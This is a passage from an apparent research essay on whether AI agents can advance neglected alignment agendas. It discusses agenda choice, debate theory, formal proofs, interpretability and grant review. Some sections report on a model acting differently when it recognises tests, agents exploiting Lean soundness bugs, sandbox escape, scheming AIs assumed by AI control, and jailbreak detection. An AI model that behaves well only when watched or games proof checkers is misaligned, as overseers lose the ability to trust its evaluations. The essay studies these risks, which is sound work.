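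Researchers could settle this by testing three kinds of team on both problems, all using the same model: one given no directions, one given directions its agents could abandon, and one in which each agent had to stay in its assigned area. If the third did best on weak-to-strong supervision but not on sycophancy, the difference would come from the problems. Whatever the result, a lab that wants to keep a neglected agenda going should forbid the agents assigned to it from returning to the popular ones.

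### When agents choose the problem

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, come closer to testing the choice of problem. They gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared the proposals with the papers people published in 2026. For one of the fields, automated research, they counted how many different tasks were covered by the proposals of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each group of agents wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

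| What guided the choice | Different tasks |
|---|---|
| Human researchers' own choices | 200 |
| Nothing beyond a description of the field | 36 |
| A list of the most common tasks and methods, with their shares of recent papers | 39 |
| An assigned topic | 125 |
| An assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals | 192 |

Without guidance, the agents covered less than a fifth as many tasks as people did. Giving them a list of crowded tasks hardly changed this, although a researcher looking for neglected work might use such a list to decide what to avoid. But the list named only common tasks, so it couldn't show the agents which areas were empty. Assigning topics made a far bigger difference, much as it did for Wen and colleagues.

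These results don't show that the agents chose badly, because Zhong and colleagues score a proposal by how well it matches what people later published. An excellent but neglected agenda would get a low score. To see whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they had eleven reviewers rate a mix of proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, proposals that matched a human paper scored 54 for expected success, while those with no match scored 47. Human papers scored around 70 in both groups.

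This counts against the hope that agents left alone will find what everybody else has missed, but not very strongly. The reviewers judged 86 percent of the AI proposals to be AI-generated, so the blinding was imperfect. The papers also had an advantage because people had already carried out and published the ideas in them, while nobody had filtered out the AI proposals that would fail in practice. None of the six models in the study was a leading lab's strongest. Reviewers with conventional views might also mark down a good neglected idea for the same reasons people had neglected it.

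Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents are worse at turning a problem into a workable approach than at finding the problem. That conclusion fits agents with an assigned topic better than agents choosing freely, because the latter took up so few tasks.

### What agents seem to prefer

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight models a project's goal and results and asked them to choose between two next steps, one suggested in the project's own paper and the other in a similar paper. Each model saw each pair twice, with the order swapped. Individual models chose the own-paper suggestion both times in 45 to 67.5 percent of the 80 pairs, and the alternative both times in 15 to 36 percent.

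The models often disagreed with the paper on the same questions. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative. In several of the common patterns, they chose testing the existing work at larger scale or in more settings over a new method or application, although Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of option was available. In a small trial, people chose the paper's suggestion only 61 percent of the time, so disagreeing with it is weak evidence of bad taste.

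AI models also tend to combine existing work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. An agent with this tendency might often propose combining infra-Bayesianism with interpretability without ever working on infra-Bayesianism's own open problems.

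Neither experiment had models compare whole agendas, and neither did the test by Baig and colleagues. The safety proposals in that test were all empirical, so it can't show whether a model would favor an empirical proposal over a theoretical one.

Developers could train agents to have better taste, but the result would depend on what they rewarded. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes models that predict which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. That would help an agent choose a method. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to judge the potential of research more broadly, with citations as the reward. The trained judge still did well when it compared papers on similar topics, so it had learned more than which topics are popular. But an agenda with three researchers has few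 people to cite it, however good it is. *TastyBench* also tries to measure taste through citations, but warns that they are probably a flawed measure.

### Whether agents from different labs would choose differently

A lab might not get much more variety by using models from several companies. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), twelve models proposed hypotheses from the same scientific papers, and the hypotheses from different models were almost as similar as repeated attempts by one model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71 to 82 percent between different models' answers to open-ended questions.

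Those percentages are hard to interpret, because any two answers to the same question will have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the earlier study used answers to different questions as its baseline and never measured how similar people's answers would be. A fairer baseline would be answers to the same question that express different ideas. This objection is a good one, and it also weakens the result about hypotheses. The agreement that Trehan and Chopra found is harder to dismiss, because their models chose between two fixed options and the result didn't depend on a similarity score.

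If models share preferences, those preferences could also influence human researchers. A student who asks Claude which safety problem to work on may get much the same answer as many other students, so an agenda that models rarely recommend could stop attracting new researchers even before any lab hands research to agents. There is little evidence on how much this happens, and Arcadia Impact's blog-post run added almost none.

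Human researchers also cluster when they work without AI. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment*, an agenda with more than 200 research directions, includes the complaint that safety researchers, especially junior ones, were crowding into a few areas such as interpretability, scalable oversight and jailbreaking. A fair test of AI agents would compare them with actual researchers rather than with an ideal field in which every good idea gets its share of attention.

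### Whether AI narrows the range of topics in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues conducted the largest study of AI's effect on what scientists work on, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 percent smaller range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

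One likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* describes the worry that AI may narrow research to those areas. Each scientist can gain by moving to a data-rich topic even if the field loses. Alignment research could narrow in the same way if teams move to topics that have benchmarks.

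However, the study is a loose guide to what agents would do. Physics World reports that it covered physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine from 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI was nothing like today's agents, and people still chose the problems. A 4.6 percent contraction is also small compared with the difference between 200 tasks and 36. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their choice of topic.

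AI can also widen the range of topics that scientists study. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied the effects of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They found no similar shift so far in early drug development. Before AlphaFold, information about the neglected proteins had been slow and expensive to get. Agents might do something similar for a neglected alignment agenda, though someone would first have to assign them to it. They might work through examples, fill in proofs and write a decent introduction, so that newcomers would need months rather than years to get started.

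### How to test the choice of agenda

To find out what agents would choose, researchers could ask 100 of them, from several companies, to divide 1,000 agent-weeks among alignment agendas so as to reduce AI risk as much as possible. Each agent would read equally long descriptions of seven agendas, including each agenda's theory of change and the best objections to it, and could add an agenda of its own. A control group of human researchers would do the same task.

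The researchers would then change the descriptions to find out what drives the choices:

- **Popularity.** Some agents would read that an agenda has three researchers, and others that it has 300. An agent looking for neglected work should usually give more to the smaller one. If agents consistently gave more to the larger one, they would be following the crowd.
- **Merit.** In some copies, one step in the theory of change would contain a serious flaw. Agents that understood the agenda should cut its budget, while agents relying on its reputation might not notice. Other copies would contain a harmless change of the same length.
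- **Familiarity.** A few of the agendas would be invented, because a model might recognize infra-Bayesianism from its description and repeat what people have written about it.

Entropy would be useful here too for describing how an agent divides its budget, but not as a target. An agent that split its budget equally among the seven agendas would score the maximum of 2.81 bits without showing any judgment.

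A more expensive version would test whether the agents' choices were good. Researchers would assign ten agents for 1,000 hours each to every agenda that agents favored but lab leaders had rejected, and to each of a random sample of the other rejected agendas. At $22 per agent-hour, each agenda would cost about $220,000. Experts would then rate the results without knowing how each agenda had been chosen. If the agents' picks did no better than the random ones, a lab that wanted to revive neglected agendas could choose them at random instead.

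## Whether AI agents can carry theoretical agendas forward

A lab that picked neglected agendas at random would eventually pick a theoretical one, and its agents would then have to do theory. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that labs do hardly any theory. He thinks this is because experiments have worked so well for machine learning researchers for so long. But he also thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because a computer can check a proof.

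Irving argues for theory on the grounds that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence yet, but a researcher can write down a mathematical model of one. Today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them are a poor guide to a debate with hundreds of turns.

Proof is only one part of the work, which has four steps:

1. **Choosing a definition.** Someone turns a vague worry into a mathematical property that captures it.
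2. **Stating a theorem.** Someone says exactly what should follow, and under which assumptions.
3. **Proving it.**
4. **Applying it.** Someone finds out whether the assumptions hold, at least roughly, for real AI systems.

A computer can check the third step. People still have to judge the other three.

### A guarantee for debate

Debate researchers worry about what they call the obfuscated arguments problem, which emerged from an experiment at OpenAI. Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. The honest debater could insist that there was a mistake somewhere, but the liar could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake could point to it.

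*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by limiting how fragile an argument may be. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and an AI, Alice, defends the claim by saying that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of finding one of them by picking a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single paper that doesn't would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50.

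The definition that makes this precise is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of errors large enough to flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight with which he can do this:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ

With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

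Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds the debate's limit on ρ. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with heavier ones more likely, and Alice has to break that one down in turn. After d rounds, a person judges the simple claim that is left.

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds, whatever strategy she uses. If her answer is right and she can find a sturdy enough argument at every level, she always wins. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate catches a wrong answer at least one time in 64, so about 190 debates would catch it 95 percent of the time. Checking every branch of the argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgments.

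The proof is short. If Alice's answer is wrong, her false sub-claims are a set of errors that flips the conclusion, so their combined weight is at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, and these probabilities multiply over d rounds. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol needing far fewer human judgments must do more than ask people for verdicts.

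Applying the theorem is harder because it assumes that the person's final verdict is correct and that an honest Alice can find a sturdy argument, which may not exist for a given question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Labs would use debate to train models, but most of the theory covers debaters who already know how the judge decides. Some of the results change when the debaters have to learn this. In one of the paper's examples, two opponents who play well by a standard measure can still give the wrong answer in half of the rounds, while two cooperating debaters are wrong at most once.

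Mistaken verdicts also do more damage in debate than in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess and k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes. In debate, k mistaken verdicts can cause a multiple of k extra mistakes, and the multiple grows as the learning problem gets harder.

Lechner and colleagues also question how the theory defines an AI's advantage over people. The theory usually defines it as extra computing power, but they think a real AI's advantage is more likely to be what it has learned about the world. The theorem by Li and colleagues still holds for the game they defined, but labs may end up training models to play a different one.

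### Africa's forecasts and the proofs of autumn 2026

In March 2026, Africa sorted alignment research into four categories, based on criteria such as how easily people can check a task and how well they can specify it.

| Category | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months, for most alignment tasks |
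| B. Open-ended work within a field | Proving a new property of a debate protocol | On a moderate projection, agents could take over open-ended experiments by mid-2027 |
| C. Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | AI helps by a factor of about two, with no sudden jump within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

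Africa thought formalization was the bottleneck for most of the agendas on Africa's own team. Three of the five said outright that they hadn't found the right precise questions.

Africa also tentatively forecast that AI would automate well-scoped theoretical work 6 to 12 months after empirical machine learning. At the time, the best models solved about half the problems on the easier tiers of a hard mathematics benchmark, close to their score on a difficult software benchmark. Africa concluded that well-scoped mathematics was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering.

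For proofs, that forecast already looks too pessimistic. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects a network with the least total weight, solving a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI," with their own part being to verify, simplify and clarify.

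Finding a new algorithm belongs in Africa's category B, so agents had moved well beyond routine lemmas within nine months. OpenAI's agents often needed human help even with research tasks of less than a day. These measures are too different to compare precisely, but they give no sign that agents are worse at proof than at experimental work, and agents may be better at it.

The comparison does favor mathematics. Labs announce the problems their agents solve and say less about the ones they don't. Famous problems also come with an agreed statement and decades of earlier work. A theorist in agent foundations may spend years working out how to define an agent, while Khanna, Putterman and Song could start from an established definition of a minimum spanning tree.

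The autumn proofs are therefore weak evidence about Africa's other forecast, that people would still have to judge formalizations for 18 months (until September 2027). Africa admitted that the quantitative evidence was thin and asked readers to suggest a good benchmark. Africa also said the forecast could prove wrong if someone developed a quick way to turn a proposed definition into testable predictions. Agents could then try hundreds of definitions, much as they now try hundreds of training methods.

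### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* says Lean is becoming essential to various AI safety proposals, which makes bugs in Lean a concern. A soundness bug would let Lean accept a proof of something false, and an agent trained to get proofs accepted would have a reason to look for one.

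A more ordinary danger is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Suppose a lab asks agents to prove that a debater is honest, and an agent defines honesty as never contradicting an earlier statement. A debater that always tells the same lie would meet that definition, and Lean would accept the proof because it is valid.

Many people will also read the agent's summary instead of the proof. Pfau thinks such explanations are fairly reliable for now, because models have learned from people who wrote up their own proofs. He expects them to become less reliable as models go beyond what people have done, because training will then rely more on which explanations people prefer.

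Software verification shows how much agents can do once a specification exists. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, though in some cases it first had to fix bugs. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash from a memory error on any input up to a set size. By comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years.

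Nobody can yet define a scheming model as exactly as engineers can define a memory error. Agents could perhaps prove that the code running a trained model multiplies every matrix correctly, but the same code could run an honest model or a scheming one, because the difference lies in billions of learned numbers. A proof about the model's goals would need a formal definition of those goals and a way to reason about the numbers. Verified software could still help with AI control, for example by eliminating some of the bugs an agent might use to escape its sandbox.

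### How alignment theorists use AI now

Theorists differ in how much work they give to AI. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools can develop rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Lechner and colleagues were more cautious, using ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm some proof ideas and examples but writing and verifying all the proofs themselves. Their paper came out in the same month as the one on minimum spanning trees, so the difference probably reflects the researchers' choices more than the models' abilities.

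ARC wants to explain how a neural network produces its behavior, well enough to predict what the network will do in new situations. ARC's executive director, Christiano, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its researchers already use AI extensively and that it is hiring someone to automate its work as quickly as possible. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Even so, Christiano doesn't want to leave this kind of conceptual research to future AIs, partly because what they produce may still be slop.

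ARC has also turned part of its theory into a contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites people to improve its methods for estimating how simple neural networks with random weights behave. The usual method is to run a network on many random inputs, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. ARC wants to match or beat that method by analyzing the network's structure. Agents could improve their solutions to such a problem step by step, but people first had to decide that a random network was a useful stand-in for a trained one, which is still uncertain.

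*What comes with cheap math?* describes an agent foundations project that its author calls "vibe research," done with a good deal of help from AI. The author takes existing results on when it makes sense to defer to someone else's judgment and extends them to logical induction, a theory of how to form reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The aim is a formal account of when people can justifiably trust an AI. The author thinks Anthropic's Fable would have done the job better than the model used. This is encouraging for agent foundations, but a person chose both the question and the framework.

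*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies infra-Bayesianism to learning agents, which is a start on the application step. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation a related kind of cautious learning needs in bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The amount of computation matters because even a theory with excellent guarantees is useless if no computer could apply it in time.

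### Why a thousand agents may not be a thousand times faster

Each step in debate theory has depended on the one before. The original 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when debaters' computing power is limited. A 2024 protocol avoided obfuscated arguments for a narrow class of problems, and a 2025 protocol covered a broader class but gave a weaker guarantee. Li and colleagues then strengthened the guarantee for that broader class. In 2018, a thousand AI agents could have proved many more theorems about the original game without noticing that it left out the main difficulty.

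AI agents might have noticed the problem, which Irving says is easy to write down as a theoretical model now that people know about it. But someone first had to suspect that unlimited computing power was a bad assumption, and more proofs based on that assumption wouldn't have helped.

Suppose each round of theoretical research takes 8 weeks to find and criticize a definition and 16 weeks to prove something about it. If agents cut the proof to a day, a round takes just over 8 weeks and the research goes about three times as fast. Adding another ten thousand agents would make almost no difference unless they sped up work on the definition.

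Searching for a proof is much easier to divide up, because only one agent has to succeed. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, or about a century of combined agent time. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents had help knowing which method to try, which is the hardest part of the search to divide.

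Christiano expects even very capable AIs to have trouble dividing up work when calendar time is short. People may also have to decide whether to trust an AI's solution in an unfamiliar field before they have had time to understand it. Resolution gives a similar reason for putting several theoretical agendas in one organization. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have very few chances to build on one another's work.

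### Proof, definitions or lack of interest

Choosing the right definitions now looks like a bigger obstacle than proving a good theorem once someone has stated it, especially in agent foundations. Resolution, which is betting heavily on automation, says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet match the best researchers' judgment about which theorems are worth proving.

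Lack of interest is a weaker explanation than it used to be, at least for debate. Three related papers came out between July and October 2026. *How to Avoid Debate* develops an alternative in which a single AI proves its answers to a verifier. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyzes a version of debate with cross-examination. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* extends to debate an impossibility result about keeping an AI's evidence secret from its supervisors. One of the researchers who worked with Li is at Google DeepMind, so Irving's remark about labs has exceptions. Resolution also plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its interests include agent foundations.

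The basic definitions of infra-Bayesianism date from 2020, so agents have something to work with. Very few people work on it, and that shortage may be what is holding it back. Proofs that take little effort to produce could help it more than they help agendas that still lack a first good definition.

Application has the worst record of the four steps. Resolution says no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models. It also says not to expect proven guarantees for neural networks. It proposes trying to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then moving real training closer to those assumptions and testing the results by experiment. Africa describes Google DeepMind's work on debate as slow, even with a strong team and access to automation. The team ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as AI jurors that tended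 to make the same mistakes.

To test which obstacle matters most, researchers could collect 50 precisely stated open problems from these agendas and give agents the same budget for each. If the agents solved 40 and the theorists' plans hardly changed, a lack of proofs was not the main obstacle.

Researchers could test a model's judgment about definitions by taking one whose training data ends before November 2026, giving it the earlier literature on debate, and asking what the theory leaves out. Lechner and colleagues' answer was that the debaters have to learn. If the model ranked this fifteenth of twenty suggestions, that would fit Africa's view that AI can brainstorm formalizations but can't yet tell which one matters. If models often ranked such points near the top, in several fields, Africa's 18 months would start to look too long.

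Resolution will test how much neglect has held theoretical agendas back, since it has money, agents and people who want to do theory. If it produces a training method that a lab adopts, neglect was probably a large part of the problem. If it has hundreds of correct theorems by 2028 and no lab has changed how it trains models, more agents and more money for proofs won't be enough.

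## Whether credibility picks out the right agendas

Some agendas are probably neglected for good reason. Jurkovic advised researchers to win credibility because labs will assign agents to work that lab leaders respect. Following that advice makes AI safer only if the work those leaders respect is also useful for safety.

There is reason to expect that credibility often picks out the right agendas. If a theorist can't explain to a dozen capable colleagues how her theorem would change the way anyone trains a model, her argument is quite often missing a step, though she may just be bad at explaining. An agreed theory of change also lets other people notice failure. Anyone can check a team's promise that its tool will catch harmful requests of a kind it has never seen, whereas a team that promises only deeper understanding can carry on for years without anyone being able to tell whether it has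 failed.

A skeptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, proposed that a line of research should at least have either a practical task on which it can show improvement or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. The skeptic worried about work that had neither, though another passage in the dialogue allows for some very speculative bets with no clear theory of change.

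### How interpretability won and lost support

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by starting with its smallest parts. It grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. So it had plenty of credibility by 2023, and the dialogue was partly about whether its results justified that credibility.

Researchers often measure an explanation in three steps:

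1. They replace the output of one part of the model with its average value, which makes the model worse at predicting text.
2. They replace that part with a simple rule that does what the explanation says it does.
3. They calculate how much of the lost performance comes back.

Suppose the model's prediction error rises from 3.0 to 3.5 without the part and falls to 3.25 with the rule in its place. The explanation then accounts for half of the part's effect. One of the best examples in the dialogue was a component of GPT-2 Small that discourages the model from repeating earlier words. A broad description accounted for 77 percent of its effect, and a more specific one accounted for 30 to 40 percent.

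Explanations that accounted for 40 to 60 percent of a model's performance looked like a decent start on a very hard problem. The skeptics objected that most of what a model learns about text is easy, so even GPT-2 Small achieves most of GPT-4's performance on this scale. By their rough estimate, an explanation that accounted for 98 percent of GPT-4's performance would describe a model only about as good as GPT-3.5. An explanation that accounted for 90 percent could therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessors.

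Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who defended the field, called this a compelling point. But he thought the differences that matter for safety might lie in a few crucial places, and that some of the missing performance might come from the crude way researchers remove parts. He also said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he were convinced it needed 99 percent.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into readable features. The team judged them mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for the tool to be useful.

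Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, then tried a practical task, detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, though they had expected readable features to carry over better to new jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit its training data, and one using about 20 did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap.

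*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods could achieve similar results. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the results are not entirely independent, but Smith and colleagues also point to other groups' failed attempts to steer models and remove knowledge from them. By April 2025 the team had made autoencoders a lower priority, though it still found them useful for spotting problems in datasets.

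In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and would choose problems that had a practical test. The paper's main example was an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior on existing tests had dropped to zero because it had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented being tested, misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

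This looks to me like slow self-correction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Marks and other critics, and acknowledges that Rohin Shah, a colleague at Google DeepMind, was right about many of these points well before the team. The skeptics made their case in 2023, yet the team spent much of the following year improving a score it couldn't interpret. But the change of priorities came only about 16 months after the dialogue, which is quick for a scientific field.

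The correction depended on a practical task and a simple rival method to compare with. A lab with a thousand agents could have made the same mistake much faster, by having them reduce reconstruction error for a month. It could also have discovered the mistake in days if someone had asked for the comparison. An agenda without such a task might keep too much support, or too little, for a long time.

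The change may also have gone too far. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding models, arguing that people who know why an alignment method works have a better idea of when it will stop working. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although the team does this by training new models that are easier to interpret.

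Gao also describes how credibility can work against good research. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so progress means passing slightly stricter tests than before. But the results look no more impressive than earlier ones, and nobody wants to write that paper. An executive comparing such a paper with an earlier, less rigorous one might well prefer the earlier one.

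Nobody has settled whether Gao or Nanda is right. One reader doubted that any person could fully understand a large model, but still wanted some people to work on Gao's kind of agenda. Google DeepMind doesn't want that work to stop either. The agenda has survived so far because researchers at another lab believe in it, and that protection would weaken if every lab took advice on priorities from similar models.

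### How much researchers agree on theories of change

Experts would give a lab incompatible answers about which theory of change to believe. The agenda with the most people adjusts models by optimizing their outputs. According to Arb Research's review, it relies on many assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. AI control, by contrast, starts by assuming that early powerful AIs are scheming. A lab can sensibly do both as a hedge, but it can't claim that experts agree on how either will make AI safe.

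Researchers also disagree about whether theories of change are a good way to choose research. In a comment on Google DeepMind's new approach, Ngo objected that it is nearly impossible to foresee what the most important breakthroughs will achieve, which resembles the objection to metrics. Ngo thought that only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability seemed robustly good, and was unsure whether much of the rest helped or did harm. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from more incremental work, and that such work on AI safety substantially reduces the expected risk.

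Surveys give a rough idea of how widespread such differences are. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did. Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's score for promise was the product of its two average ratings. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

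The ranking is a weak guide to neglected agendas. The 53 experts gave 546 assessments of 105 areas, or about five per area, and only three people rated the importance of the top area. The experts chose areas they knew, and many of those invited had written the papers that defined each area, so some scores may reflect researchers' enthusiasm for their own area. The analysis also excluded areas with fewer than three ratings. If only infra-Bayesianism's own researchers felt able to judge it, three of them would have had to answer the survey for it to be included, and only about one in ten people responded.

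Multiplying the scores also penalizes long-term work. An area with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, less than the 12.25 for an area with 3.5 on both. O'Brien and colleagues list eight areas that experts considered highly important but not tractable on a $10 million budget, including a mechanistic understanding of how models reason. The experts answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before agents could do much research. If agents now let the same budget fund much more research, some of those tractability ratings are out of date.

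Almost everyone in the survey (52 of 53) named at least one area as both important and tractable, but that optimism doesn't seem to extend to the field as a whole. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally don't think the field is on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well. If they are right about coverage, even a perfect ranking of existing agendas would leave out good ones.

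CaML, a group that wants AI systems to be compassionate, asked in *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* whether deceptive AIs will hide their features from interpretability tools. On an effective altruism forum, 84 percent of respondents agreed that they will. A panel of 14 researchers was split, with an average of 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5 and a standard deviation of 2.6, about what one would see if half had answered 3 and half −2. Many of the panelists specialize in animal welfare or extreme suffering, so their views may not be typical. Still, whether interpretability can catch scheming depends heavily on the answer, and a lab leader could find a credible person to support either one.

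### What studies of grant review found

Other sciences have better data on how well experts choose. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the review scores of more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2008 with the grants' later results, adjusting for the applicant's record and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer related patents. So the reviewers could judge a proposal's prospects better than they could have from the applicant's reputation alone.

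But all of these proposals had received funding, so the study can't show what the rejected ones would have achieved. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the data for proposals with scores in the top fifth and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly. Reviewers may be decent at weeding out weak proposals but much worse at choosing among good ones.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers treat new ideas, in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They assigned 15 medical research proposals at random to each of 142 researchers, which gave 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result is surprising, but specialists may see more of the flaws in proposals from their own field.

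In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early with similar fields whose leaders were still alive. After the deaths, papers by the scientists' collaborators declined, while papers by outsiders rose by about 8 percent. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field.

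These findings only partly apply to a company directing agents. Li and Agha provide the best evidence for trusting credibility, but their reviewers were specialists judging proposals in established fields, where thousands of past grants had shown what success looks like. Lab executives judging agent foundations have no such record to learn from. Citations are also a poor measure of whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence.

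The bias against novelty seems more likely to carry over, because it appeared even when capable scientists reviewed the work. Cheap agents could make it less harmful, because a lab can support an odd agenda with a fraction of a percent of its agents, whereas a medical funder that supports an odd proposal may have to turn down a good conventional one.

AI agents don't have careers to protect, so they may contradict a famous researcher more readily than outsiders did. But they also learn from that researcher's papers. If a lab's models have learned the researcher's view of which problems matter, that view could keep influencing the field long after the researcher has left.

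### Problems that leaders can't see

Credibility also affects when labs release their models. As noted earlier, Dai argues that solving the safety problems leaders can see may bring a release forward while less obvious ones remain. Agents could make this worse if they mostly speed up checkable work. Suppose the obvious problems would take people five years to solve, and the obscure ones would also take five. If agents made work on the obvious problems ten times as fast and work on the obscure ones twice as fast, the obvious problems would be solved in six months. If leaders then released the model, a fifth of the work on the obscure problems would be finished.

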